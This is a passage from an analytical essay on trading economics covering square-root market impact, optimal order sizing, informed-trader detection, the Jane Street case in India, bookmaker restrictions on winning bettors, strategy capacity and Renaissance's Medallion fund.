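Maitrier and colleagues argue in the "double" square-root study that the cause is mechanical. They examined 100 heavily traded Tokyo securities and found that even a single child order moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size. This effect fades with the square root of time, and the overlapping effects of successive child orders add up to the curve for the whole metaorder. The law still held when they shuffled the traders' identities, so that each artificial metaorder combined trades by unrelated people.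 This is good evidence that an individual trader's motives matter little, but the shuffling kept the real sequence of trades and any information in it.

They favour hidden supply as the explanation. Many investors would sell at a higher price but have not posted an offer. Few would sell just above the current price, because most people willing to do so have already sold, but the number grows steadily at higher prices. If supply at a distance d above the current price is proportional to d, the total supply up to that point is proportional to d², so buying Q shares raises the price in proportion to √Q. In the standard version of this theory, however, the square-root relationship begins at order sizes about 300 times larger than it does in real markets.

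*Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart 2026) starts instead from the fact that price changes are very hard to predict. If they would be hard to predict with or without a particular trader, and the trader's orders are unrelated to the news, then the trader's own impact must also be a series of unpredictable steps. A random walk of n steps typically ends about √n from where it began, so the impact grows with the square root of the number of steps.

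Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, object that a random walk can end on either side of its starting point, so its average movement is zero, whereas the square-root law describes an average rise after buying. For a random walk to explain that rise, other traders would have to notice that a metaorder had begun, which is very hard when trades are anonymous. They also think Bonart's argument implies that an isolated metaorder, long after the trader's last one, should not obey the law. The records of their hedge fund, Capital Fund Management, seem to contradict this, though they say the question should be re-examined.

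A follow-up, Bonart's *Diffusive Market Impact* (2026), suggests how a market could adapt to a trader without identifying anyone. Many arbitrageurs each trade away the small pattern they can predict, and together they remove all the patterns. This requires the arbitrageurs to know collectively how the price would have moved without the trader, which is a strong assumption. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) removes features of a model market one at a time and finds that the square-root law largely breaks down only when order splitting or the arrival of new offers is removed.

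If price impact is mechanical, a superior forecaster pays no more than an ignorant trader for an order of the same size. If the market instead adapts to each trader's habits, as Bonart argues, costs measured on today's traders may be a poor guide to what a very different trader would pay.

### The best order size

Suppose a forecaster has an edge of a on a share, such as 1%. The price rises along a square-root curve during the purchase, so on average the forecaster pays two-thirds of the final impact. Counting only the cost of getting in:

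profit = aQ − (2/3) × Y × s × Q × √(Q/V)

It pays to keep buying until the last child order costs as much as the whole edge, which happens when Y × s × √(Q/V) = a. The best order size is therefore:

Q = V × (a / Ys)²

At that size, impact takes two-thirds of the edge and the forecaster keeps one-third:

profit = aQ/3 = V × a³ / (3Y²s²)

The forecaster also has to sell. If the price recovers from the purchase before the sale, and selling has the same impact as buying, total costs double. The best order and its profit then both shrink to a quarter of what they were. The table uses a daily volume of $1 billion, a volatility of 2% and a Y of 1.

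| Edge | Best order, entry costs only | Profit | Best order, entry and exit costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.5 million | $830 | $625,000 | $210 |
| 1% | $250 million | $830,000 | $62.5 million | $210,000 |

Profit rises with the cube of the edge, because a forecaster with ten times the edge can trade 100 times as much and earn ten times as much on each dollar. Accuracy is therefore far more valuable than the earlier table on repeated bets suggested, where a tenfold rise in R² only tripled the information ratio. The same rise would roughly triple the typical edge and increase the best possible profit about 32-fold, for a trader with enough capital. The profit would also be four times as large if Y were 0.5.

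Even so, these sums are small compared with what the $10 million account growing at 2% a day would need. On the last day of its first year, it would have to make $29 million. After entry and exit costs, that would take about 140 trades with a 1% edge. A year later it would need about 20,000 such trades in a day, far more than the number of companies whose shares trade $1 billion a day.

### Perfect foresight for one day

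A forecaster who knew tomorrow's closing prices would have an edge equal to each day's full price movement. If movements follow a bell curve, their cubed size averages about 1.6 × s³. Putting this into the profit formula gives an average profit of about 0.53 × V × s, or $10.6 million a day for the share in the example.

To extend this to a whole market, assume that investors trade $1 trillion of shares a day and that every share has a volatility of 2%.

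| Assumption | Profit per day | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Entry costs only | $10.6 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| Entry and exit costs | $2.7 billion | $670 billion |
| Entry and exit costs, no order above 10% of daily volume | $0.9 billion | $230 billion |

The first total is about nine times the $300 billion a year that traders worldwide may now earn from forecasting and market making. Reaching it would require orders that average a full day's volume, and four days' volume for a share about to move by 4%. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, researchers typically observe the law in orders of up to about a tenth of daily volume. In the Tokyo data, the impact seemed to level off after about 50 child orders, which suggests that the law may fail for very large orders. Other traders may have noticed the buyer and come forward to sell, or large orders may tend to go ahead only when plenty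 of shares are on offer.

The last row stays within the tested range of order sizes, and its figure is still enormous. But like the other rows, it assumes that nobody reacts to the trading. A single trader would be on the right side of every price movement and, on days with large movements, would account for a tenth of both the buying and the selling in almost every share. Others would soon notice prices moving a day before the news. Bonart says his framework does not cover a strategy that creates conditions the market has not experienced before, and there is no good reason to expect a formula fitted to ordinary funds to cover one either.

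### Buying the whole market

The calculation also treats each share separately. On a day when most shares are about to rise, the forecaster would buy nearly all of them at once, and the money would have to come from outside the share market.

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that investing $1 in the stock market raises its total value by about $5. Standard rational models imply a rise of only about five cents. Moving $100 billion from bonds into a $50 trillion stock market would raise prices by about 1% on the paper's estimate, compared with 0.01% under the standard models.

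Their explanation is that most of the money in the market belongs to institutions with little freedom to respond to price changes. A fund that has promised to keep 80% of its assets in shares can't sell most of them when they look expensive. If few owners will sell, prices have to rise a long way before a new buyer can find shares to buy.

Gabaix and Koijen estimated the effect from flows specific to particular large investors, after removing the part common to all of them. They removed the common part because it may respond to the same news that moves prices, so the remaining flows are more likely to cause price changes. Vayanos (2020), discussing an early version of the paper, called the estimates "surprisingly large" but not out of line with evidence from central banks' bond purchases. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, used the theory of hidden supply to derive a smaller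 multiplier of around one for individual companies.

Van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, argue that such estimates of investors' responsiveness to prices can be wrong by orders of magnitude. To show why, they imagine that the Federal Reserve credibly promises to keep a share's price 1% higher for a year. Investors have no reason to sell at once, since they can sell at the higher price later. A researcher would see no selling and conclude that investors hardly respond to prices, even though they would sell heavily just before the support ended. *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing* finds a smaller error for a related measure, with the estimated response at about 40% of the true one.

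Chaudhry (2026), in a discussion also titled *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, replies with a comparison to grocery shopping. Shoppers stock up on cereal if it is 10% cheaper for one day, but not if the discount is permanent. Both responses are real, but the response to a permanent change is the right one for predicting the effect of lasting purchases. The two sides are fairly close on that effect, since van Binsbergen and colleagues accept that permanent purchases could plausibly have a multiplier of 2 or more, even in a market without special frictions.

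The price impact of a forecaster's trades depends on how long it holds its positions. Other investors will trade much more aggressively against a price rise that they expect to reverse within a week, so the multiplier of 5 probably overstates the cost of quick trades. The multiplier is more relevant to a fund with trillions of dollars that wants to move into shares for months. Such a fund could also benefit from inelastic markets while it was still small. If ordinary flows of money push prices this far, prices must often be wrong, and a trader who could predict the flows would have a larger edge.

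## Finding counterparties who will keep trading

A forecaster can trade only while someone else is willing to take the other side. The square-root law describes what large orders cost while counterparties remain willing. Those who keep losing to the same trader can also offer that trader worse prices, refuse the trader's orders or complain to a regulator.

### How market makers price the risk of informed customers

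*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows that a market maker must charge buyers more than it pays sellers just to break even. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, covers its losses to customers who know more than it does.

Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. A share m of traders know which. They buy if the answer is 100 and sell if it is 0. Everyone else buys or sells at random. A buy order is therefore more likely when the asset is worth 100, with a probability of (1 + m)/2, than when it is worth 0, with a probability of (1 − m)/2. To break even, the market maker must charge what the asset is worth on average when somebody wants to buy it, and pay what it is worth on average when somebody wants to sell:

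ask = 50(1 + m)

bid = 50(1 − m)

| Informed share of traders | Bid | Ask | Spread | Informed trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 | 50.5 | 1 | 49.5 |
| 10% | 45 | 55 | 10 | 45 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the second row, 500 buy orders would include about 50 from informed traders and 450 from uninformed traders. The market maker loses 45 on each of the 50 and gains an average of 5 on each of the 450, so its losses and gains both total 2,250. *Components of the bid/ask spread* (Glosten and Harris, 1988) calls the part of the spread that covers these losses the adverse-selection component. Uninformed traders pay this component, and in practice some of them stop trading when it gets too large. The informed share of orders then rises, which widens the spread again.

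The spread also depends on how accurate the informed traders are. If their forecasts are right with probability q, the ask becomes 50(1 + m(2q − 1)). When 10% of traders are informed, the spread is 1 if they are right 55% of the time and 10 if they are always right. A perfect forecaster therefore costs the market maker ten times as much as one who trades equally often but is right 55% of the time.

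Market makers also learn from the orders they receive. In the second row, a single purchase raises the estimated value from 50 to 55, and ten consecutive purchases raise it to about 88. Large orders have a similar effect in Easley and O'Hara's model (*Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets*, 1987), where the size of a trade affects the price because it changes what people think the asset is worth.

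### Hiding among uninformed traders

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with one insider, "noise traders" who trade at random, and market makers who see only the combined order. The insider knows that buying more today will raise later prices, and so holds back.

Suppose the noise traders' combined order is typically 1 million shares in either direction, and the share's true value typically differs from its price by $10. With only one round of trading, an insider who knows the share is priced $10 too low buys 1 million shares. This raises the price by $5 on average and leaves a profit of $5 million. If the insider can trade continuously until the news comes out, the expected profit doubles to $10 million. The price moves gradually towards the true value and reaches it just as the news becomes public.

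The insider's typical order is as large as the noise traders' order, no matter how valuable the information is. If the typical mispricing were $20 instead of $10, market makers would move the price twice as far for each share bought, so the insider would trade the same amount and earn twice as much.

In the earlier calculation with the square-root law, profit grew with the cube of the edge because trading costs did not depend on the forecaster's skill. In Kyle's model, profit grows only in proportion to the edge because market makers know how much the insider is likely to know and set prices accordingly. A new forecaster's profit might grow at a rate closer to the cube of its edge until other traders discovered how good it was.

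### How dealers detect informed orders

Economists have tried to measure informed trading from public records. The best-known measure, PIN (the probability of informed trading), assumes that uninformed buy and sell orders arrive at a steady rate, and that informed traders add either buy or sell orders, but not both, on days with private news. Suppose a share attracts 160 uninformed orders every day and 100 informed orders on the 40% of days with private news. Informed orders then average 40 a day, so PIN is 40/(40 + 160), or 20%.

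David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara later developed VPIN, a version for fast electronic markets. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume and measures the imbalance between buying and selling in each. A block with 7,000 shares bought and 3,000 sold has an imbalance of 40%, and VPIN is the average over recent blocks. Its inventors reported that VPIN was unusually high before the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found that it peaked after the crash, and that most of its apparent predictive power came from a mechanical link with trading volume. VPIN's inventors disputed their calculations. VPIN is a weak tool for exposing a careful trader because its value depends so heavily on how people calculate it.

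Dealers who know their customers can do much better by checking where the price goes after each customer's trades. If a dealer sells a client 1 million euros at $1.1001 and the market price is $1.1004 a minute later, the dealer has lost $300. One such loss means little, but the dealer can easily identify a client whose trades regularly end this way. Álvaro Cartea, Gerardo Duran-Martin and Leandro Sánchez-Betancourt have trained machine-learning models on a currency broker's records to predict which trades will turn out badly for the broker. The broker can then pass those trades to the wider market instead of taking the other side.

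Some currency dealers also use "last look", a brief period in which they can reject a trade after the customer has accepted their quote. If the price moves in the customer's favour during that time, the dealer can refuse the trade. In 2015 New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $150 million over its use of last look, but dealers may still use it if they disclose how it works.

In American shares, the sorting happens earlier, before orders reach an exchange. Wholesale market makers such as Citadel Securities and Virtu pay brokers for the orders of small investors, who are usually less informed than professionals. These investors often get slightly better prices than the exchange offers, but their absence leaves informed traders as a larger share of those on the exchange. In the Glosten and Milgrom example, suppose an exchange has 100 informed and 900 uninformed traders, and wholesalers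 take half of the uninformed ones. The informed share rises from 10% to about 18%, and the spread widens from 10 to about 18.

### Reporting rules and the Jane Street case

Regulators can see more of a trader's activity than any dealer can. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company must generally disclose it, and traders with large futures positions appear in confidential daily reports to the regulator. *Kyle Meets Friedman* analyses an informed investor who must disclose each trade afterwards. These disclosures reveal more of the investor's information than the price movement alone. Such rules hinder someone who builds a position over months more than someone who sells within the hour.

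A very profitable trader may also attract an investigation. In July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) temporarily barred Jane Street from the country's securities market. Fortune (2025) reports that the firm had made $4.3 billion there in just over two years. SEBI ordered the seizure of $570 million that it considered unlawful gains.

The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) describes the firm's trades on 17 January 2024. That morning, Jane Street bought about $525 million of bank shares and futures on them, and it accounted for between 15% and 25% of all trading in most of these shares while it was buying. It also built an options position, equivalent to about $3.9 billion of shares, that would gain if the bank index fell. In the afternoon it sold almost all the shares and futures at a loss, but it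 made about $88 million that day on its bank index options, which more than covered the loss. SEBI alleges that the morning purchases held the index up so that the firm could bet against it at artificially good prices.

Jane Street denies manipulation. In a letter to staff quoted by Business Standard, it called the trades "basic index arbitrage", meaning that it was exploiting a gap between option prices and share prices. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports its lawyer's argument that the shares moved independently of its trading, and even rose when it was selling. The firm also points to two official reviews in 2024 that reportedly found no proof of manipulation, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*. One review covered only 16 of the 27 months in SEBI's order, and the other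 only 17.

SEBI lifted its ban on Jane Street on 21 July 2025, after the firm deposited the disputed money, but the firm had still not resumed trading in India by early October 2026. In its appeal, Jane Street is seeking access to evidence, including details of who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replies that these details are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that the appeals tribunal has reserved its decision on the request. SEBI's investigation is still open.

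If SEBI is right, Jane Street profited by moving prices rather than predicting them, so the case is little guide to how regulators would treat an honest forecaster. SEBI states in its order that profits are "not an indication of any illegality". But it used profits to choose which days to study, starting with the 30 on which the firm had made the most from options on the bank index. The inquiry began after press reports of a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its Indian strategies. The firm's lawyer also blames a complaint from a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates for the later investigation, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*. A forecaster that made billions should expect similar attention, though SEBI stopped Jane Street only after it had made that much.

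The Indian market also shows how long losing traders can keep trading. About 1.6 million individuals and firms traded options on the bank index on 17 January 2024. The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents* cites SEBI research showing that 91% of individual traders in Indian futures and options lost money in the year to March 2025. Together they lost more than 1 trillion rupees, or about $12 billion.

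### Bookmakers can refuse to take the bet

A bookmaker usually knows each customer's name and betting history, and pays winners from its own funds. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) tested what happens to a customer with a modest edge in betting on football matches.

The researchers averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers and converted the average into a probability, rather than trying to forecast matches better than the bookmakers. They then looked for any bookmaker offering much better odds than the rest. Suppose the average payout on a home win is $2 for each $1 staked, which implies a probability of 50%. In past results, the true probability of a home win was about 3.4 percentage points lower, because bookmakers build in a margin. To be safe, the researchers subtracted 5 points and bet only if a bookmaker offered more than $2.22 (1/0.45).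 At $2.25, the expected profit would be 0.466 × 2.25 − 1, or about 5% of the stake.

| Test | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with final odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Simulation with odds one to five hours before matches | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Live odds, no money staked | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real money, mostly $50 bets | 265 | 8.5% |

The simulations are strong evidence that the odds contained errors, since random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3% over the ten years. The live results are much weaker evidence, because a random bettor would have had about a one-in-11 chance of doing as well over the last two tests combined.

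The bookmakers began to limit the researchers' accounts within a few months of the first real bets. One capped a bet at $1.25, others demanded to inspect bets by hand, and the researchers gave up, having made less than $1,000. The bookmakers probably noticed that they bet only when a bookmaker's odds were out of line with everyone else's, since their profits might still have been luck. A forecaster with a much larger edge would presumably be easier to spot.

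Britain's Gambling Commission has since collected figures from the large online bookmakers, which had restricted 643,779 accounts, or 4.31% of the total, according to SBC News (2025). They cut the maximum stake on most of these accounts and closed just over half of them, sometimes after cutting the stake. The trade publication InGame reports that 47% of restricted accounts had made a profit over their lifetime, compared with 25% of all active accounts.

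By these figures, bookmakers had restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and 3% of the others. They probably left the other profitable accounts alone because most of the owners were lucky or bet too little to matter. Serious bettors face restrictions far more often. In Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise*, 31.9% of almost 10,000 survey respondents said that a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past year, although people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

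British law allows all this. Bookmakers may not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, but Vixio quotes the Commission's chief executive, Andrew Rhodes, as saying that being a successful bettor "is not a protected characteristic".

### Betting pools and exchanges

Operators of pooled betting have much less reason to turn winners away, because they take a fixed share of all the stakes and divide the rest among the winners, so a skilled bettor takes money from other customers. Bill Benter, an American whom Las Vegas casinos had barred for counting cards at blackjack, built his fortune in pooled betting on Hong Kong horse races. He began using a statistical model to bet on them in the mid-1980s, and press accounts put his winnings at close to $1 billion. Like Kaunitz and colleagues, he treated the odds as evidence, and he combined the public's estimate of each horse's chances with his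 own.

Benter's main limit was the size of the pools. In a $1 million pool from which the operator takes 17%, a horse with $100,000 staked on it would pay $8.30 per $1 bet if it won. If the horse's true chance is 15%, a very small bet has an expected profit of 24.5%. But every extra dollar bet on the horse reduces the payout per dollar. The best stake is about $13,000, with an expected profit of only $1,500, and at $28,000 the expected profit falls to zero. Benter became rich by repeating such bets over many years in some of the world's largest pools.

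Betting exchanges match customers with one another and charge a commission, but they still need the customers who lose to keep betting. From 2011, Betfair, the largest exchange, charged its most successful customers up to 60% of their profits.

Polymarket and Kalshi apply the exchange model to elections, sport and other events. Their customers trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi reported more than $1 billion of trading on the day of the Super Bowl in February 2026. That total overstates how much one person could have bet at a good price, because trades happened throughout the day and the same contract can change hands many times. Smaller markets offer much less. In January 2026, a new Polymarket account made about $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him.

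In the best-known win, which was much larger, a French trader known as Théo made about $85 million on Polymarket by betting on Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. He had commissioned polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. Théo told the *Wall Street Journal* that other traders sometimes stopped quoting prices when they saw his account buying, so he opened more accounts to disguise his purchases. The $10 million account growing at 2% a day would, by the end of its first year, make as much as he did in about three days.

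### How far anonymity protects a winner

Théo's account did not carry his real name, but other traders could recognise it and follow its trades. Large share exchanges hide even the account, so a seller there cannot refuse a particular buyer. Sato and Kanazawa found that price impact in the Tokyo data followed almost the same square-root curve for all 1,293 individual traders they studied. This is good evidence that skilled traders can buy on exchanges on the same terms as everyone else, at least when their edge is ordinary in size.

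A trader's broker, the exchange and the regulator still know its identity. A broker that lends it money or shares can recall them, and a regulator can ban it from the market, as SEBI did with Jane Street. A trader would be harder for any one firm to recognise if it spread its trades across many brokers and countries, but regulators can still link accounts under common ownership, and SEBI treated four Jane Street companies as one trader.

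Anonymity also doesn't hide the orders themselves. A forecaster that accounts for 0.1% of a share's daily trading is almost impossible to notice, but one that tried to take a tenth of the trading in nearly every share, as in the perfect-foresight calculation, would leave an obvious pattern of heavy buying before prices rose. Market makers could raise their prices whenever they saw similar buying, even without knowing who was behind it.

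## Scaling a strategy and the record of the Medallion fund

Even if nobody recognises a successful trader, a strategy's percentage return usually falls as its capital grows, because larger orders move prices further and the best opportunities run out. Total profit peaks when capital reaches the strategy's capacity, and falls if more capital is added.

For example, the investment firm Alpha Architect quotes research in which a momentum strategy earned 4.34% a year after trading costs for a $3.7 billion fund and nothing for a $52 billion fund. The table assumes that the return falls in a straight line between those sizes.

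| Capital | Return after costs | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| $3.7 billion | 4.3% | $161 million |
| $10 billion | 3.8% | $377 million |
| $26 billion | 2.3% | $607 million |
| $40 billion | 1.1% | $431 million |
| $52 billion | 0% | 0 |

Capacity here is $26 billion, half the break-even size. If costs follow the square-root law instead, profit peaks at about $23 billion. A fund that charges a percentage of its assets has a reason to grow past the peak, but a trader using its own money does not. Even at the peak, a year of momentum trading would earn only as much as the $10 million account growing at 2% a day would earn in the last 27 trading days of its first year.

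### How much money known strategies can absorb

The momentum figures come from *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2012). It used nearly $1 trillion of actual trades by one large money manager in 19 countries, and found trading costs less than a tenth of what earlier studies had suggested. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2015) estimated costs from public trading records, and found that much less money could be invested profitably in momentum and faster-trading strategies. The table compares the two papers' figures for American shares. The ranges reflect different ways of building each portfolio.

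| Strategy | Frazzini and colleagues | Novy-Marx and Velikov |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies | $103 billion | $20–169 billion |
| Value | $83 billion | $21–51 billion |
| Momentum | $52 billion | $5–6 billion |
| Short-term reversals | $9 billion | $0.2–0.5 billion |

Novy-Marx and Velikov also give a simple formula:

capacity = M × a × s / (e × T)

M is the value of the whole market, a is the share of it that the strategy holds on each side, s is the monthly return before price impact, and T is monthly turnover. The term e is the percentage by which a price rises when net buying equals 1% of the company's shares, an estimated 6.53 on average. A momentum strategy that holds 7% of a $20 trillion market on each side, returns 0.85% a month before price impact and has a monthly turnover of 38% has a capacity of $4.8 billion. The standard academic version of momentum, which trades nearly twice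 as much, has a capacity of $1.5 billion.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Novy-Marx and Velikov add capital until the last trader to arrive earns nothing, which is also the point where total profit peaks. Frazzini and colleagues add it until the fund as a whole earns nothing. This difference can double the estimate, as in the momentum example, but it can't explain a tenfold gap.

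The shape of the cost curve probably explains much of the rest. The two teams roughly agree about the price impact of an order equal to 10% of a day's trading. For larger orders, Novy-Marx and Velikov assume that impact keeps rising in proportion to order size. At their $4.8 billion capacity, the strategy would have to buy between a third and two-thirds of a day's trading in each company, which under their assumption would raise prices by about 2.2%. If impact instead grew with the square root of order size from the same 10% starting point, prices would rise by only 0.7% to 1.1%.

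Novy-Marx and Velikov object that traders place larger orders when trading is cheap, which makes large orders look cheaper than they are. Frazzini and colleagues tested for this using new money from clients who wanted to track an index, because the manager had little choice about what to buy with it, and found the same costs. This evidence and the later evidence for the square-root law support the higher estimates for a patient trader with good execution, though an average trader would pay more.

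Frazzini and Israel work at AQR, which sells strategies of this kind, and Moskowitz advises it, so they have an interest in the answer. They reached a similar conclusion about costs in a larger study, *Trading Costs* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2018), based on $1.7 trillion of trades. Ratcliffe, Miranda and Ang estimate momentum's break-even size at $65 billion if the fund completes its trades within a day, according to Quantpedia's summary, *What is the Capacity of Smart Beta Strategies*.

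A growing trader can also change its strategy. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, simulated machine-learning strategies for investors of different sizes from 1981 to 2020. For an investor with $10 billion, a portfolio that ignored trading costs had a Sharpe ratio of about 2 before costs but lost money after them. Their own model, trained to account for costs when choosing shares, stayed profitable at that size. It relied less on short-lived signals, such as rebounds in small companies' shares, and more on slow ones such as value. The return for a given level of risk still fell as the investor grew from almost nothing to $100 billion.

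### When other funds grow

Other investors' money can use up a strategy's capacity too. In *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015) studied 3,126 American mutual funds. From 1993 to 2011, a typical fund's annual return relative to its benchmark fell by almost 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point that active funds' share of the stock market rose. Over a longer period starting in 1979, the effect was about half as large.

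That share grew from 2.4% of the market in 1979 to 16.8% in 2011. By the researchers' measure, the average fund's skill rose from 0.24% to 0.42% a month over the same years, because new managers were better than those already in the business. Performance did not improve, since every manager faced more competition. The effect of industry size remained when the researchers allowed for a simple trend over time, so it probably does not just reflect markets becoming harder to beat.

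They found less about the effect of a fund's own size. Skilled managers attract money, which makes the effect of size hard to separate from that of skill. After correcting for this, Pástor and colleagues estimated that an extra $100 million costs a fund about 0.025% a year, but they could not rule out zero. Extrapolated linearly, the estimate implies that an extra $10 billion would cost a trader about 2.5% a year, but few of the funds were large enough to provide much evidence at that scale.

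### Medallion's record

Medallion, the main fund of Jim Simons's firm Renaissance Technologies, has the best-known trading record in finance. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) reports that from 1988 to 2018 it returned an average of 66% a year before fees and about 39% after fees. Medallion had no losing years before fees.

*Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) describes finance professor Bradford Cornell's attempt to explain these returns. Cornell calculated that $100 invested in Medallion in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, before fees. The same $100 in American shares would have grown to $1,910. An investor who always knew whether shares or government bills would do better in the coming month, and switched between them, would have ended with $331,288. Medallion, which used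 borrowed money and a small edge on a great many bets, would have produced about 1,200 times as much as this perfect monthly foresight.

No investor could have turned $100 into $398.7 million, because that required reinvesting all profits for 31 years, which Medallion did not allow. The fund closed to new outside money in 1993, and *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (Rekenthaler, 2017) reports that Renaissance cashed out the remaining outside investors in 2006. The fund also pays out nearly all its profits. From 2010 to 2018 it earned more than 29% after fees every year, but its capital stayed at about $10 billion. If it had reinvested all its profits, $20 million in 1988 would have become about $80 trillion, more than half the value of all the world's listed shares.

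An average return of 66% on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year. Medallion's owners must invest their payouts elsewhere, and Rekenthaler points out that those investments will probably do much worse than Medallion.

Medallion charges 5% of capital and 44% of the remaining profit, which leaves investors with about 34% on a return of 66%. The average return after fees was higher because the fund charged less in its early years. The investors are now Renaissance's own employees, so the fees mostly move money from the fund's investors to the firm's owners. An AI trading its own money would earn the return before fees.

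### How Medallion trades

Zuckerman describes Medallion as holding thousands of long and short positions at once, some for as long as a week or two. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades, adding that "you can make billions that way".

If every trade were an even-money bet of the same size, this would be an edge of 1.5% of the stake. The yearly Sharpe ratio would be about 0.015 × √N, where N is the number of independent bets a year, or 4.7 with 100,000 bets. A witness told a Senate hearing, in testimony published by the Tax Policy Center, that Renaissance's funds made more than 100,000 trades a day. Many of those were presumably parts of the same bet, but only a tiny fraction would need to be independent to reach 100,000 bets a year. Mercer's remark is second-hand and omits the size of the gains and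 losses, so the calculation only shows that his figure is plausible.

Campbell Harvey, a finance professor who commented on Cornell's paper, thinks Medallion must have very low trading costs. He also attributes its success to staff who rarely leave, which keeps its methods secret, and to the firm's refusal to let the fund grow too large.

Zuckerman also cites "ample and cheap leverage". If Medallion's positions averaged ten times its capital, a 66% return on capital would be a 6.6% return on the positions, and a $10 billion fund would hold $100 billion of them. Price impact depends on the size of the positions, so Medallion may have reached its capacity with far more than $10 billion in the market.

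Much of this leverage came from "basket options" sold by Deutsche Bank and Barclays. Akesson explains in *Senate*, a summary of a 2014 Senate subcommittee report, that the banks opened trading accounts in their own names, while the hedge funds controlled the accounts and received the profits. Renaissance's computers ordered the trades, and the banks' systems carried them out within milliseconds. Medallion owned an option whose value depended on the account's performance. The subcommittee found that such accounts could have leverage of up to 20, while ordinary brokerage accounts in the United States were generally limited to about 2.

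The options also limited Medallion's losses. If the account lost a set amount, the bank could close it, and Medallion would lose only what it had paid for the option. Peter Brown, then Renaissance's co-chief executive, told the subcommittee that many firms had failed after trusting their models too much, and that the options gave "precisely the protection we need", Accounting Today reported. This protection was valuable to a fund that borrowed so much. In the earlier example, a sudden 3.1% fall was enough to wipe out an account with a leverage of 32.

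The subcommittee was more interested in tax. Americans pay a lower tax rate on profits from investments held for more than a year. Renaissance held many of its shares for minutes or seconds, according to FA Magazine, but it kept 60 of the options for more than a year and claimed the lower rate on the profits. The subcommittee estimated that this might have saved more than $6 billion in tax. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Renaissance Defends ‘Basket Options’ In Front Of US Senate* reports that Brown, in reply, called tax more of an afterthought. In 2021, current and former Renaissance executives and investors settled the dispute with the tax authorities. Press reports put the cost at up to $7 billion.

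### Can the figures be trusted?

Medallion does not publish audited accounts, and the public figures sometimes differ. In 2017, Rekenthaler put the fund's capital at $3.5 billion and its 2016 return at 25% after fees, both lower than the figures in Cornell's paper.

Other evidence supports the larger estimate of the fund's size. With $3.5 billion and a 25% return after fees, Medallion would have made about $1.7 billion before fees in 2016. Rekenthaler also reports that Simons alone received $1.6 billion that year. For that, he would have needed more than 90% of Medallion's profits, or a large income from Renaissance's other funds. The tax case provides evidence that does not depend on estimates of returns. The lower tax rate then saved roughly 20 cents on each dollar of profit, so avoiding $6 billion in tax implies about $30 billion of profits from the options alone.

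The exact figure of 66% is therefore unreliable, but there is little doubt that Medallion made tens of billions of dollars. Cornell found no ordinary risk that could explain its returns, and called it the "ultimate counterexample" to market efficiency. Kenneth French, Fama's co-author on the studies of luck and skill, told Whyte, "It appears that they're just better than the rest of us."

A hedge fund consultant who read Cornell's paper thought Cornell had chosen the wrong comparison, because Medallion is less like an investment fund than a trading firm such as Hudson River Trading, a technology business that needs little capital. This makes Medallion's percentage return less mysterious, since a firm that needs little capital can earn a very high return on it. It does not explain why Medallion's forecasts stayed profitable for so long.

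### Renaissance's other funds

Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside investors, which trade differently and hold their positions for longer. These funds are the best evidence that size limits Medallion, because the firm could have earned large fees by running them the same way as Medallion if that strategy worked with more money.

| Year | Medallion | Institutional Equities | Institutional Diversified Alpha |
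|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25% | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| 2018 | 76% | 8.5% | 3.2% |

The 2016 figures come from Rekenthaler and the 2018 figures from Whyte. Medallion's 25% return is after fees, but its 76% return appears to be before fees, so the two years are not directly comparable.

The gap was widest in 2020. Medallion reportedly gained 76%, while Institutional Equities lost about a fifth of its value and Diversified Alpha about a third. Renaissance's researchers had some of the best data and methods in the industry, but they could not forecast well enough over longer periods to avoid heavy losses in an unusual year.

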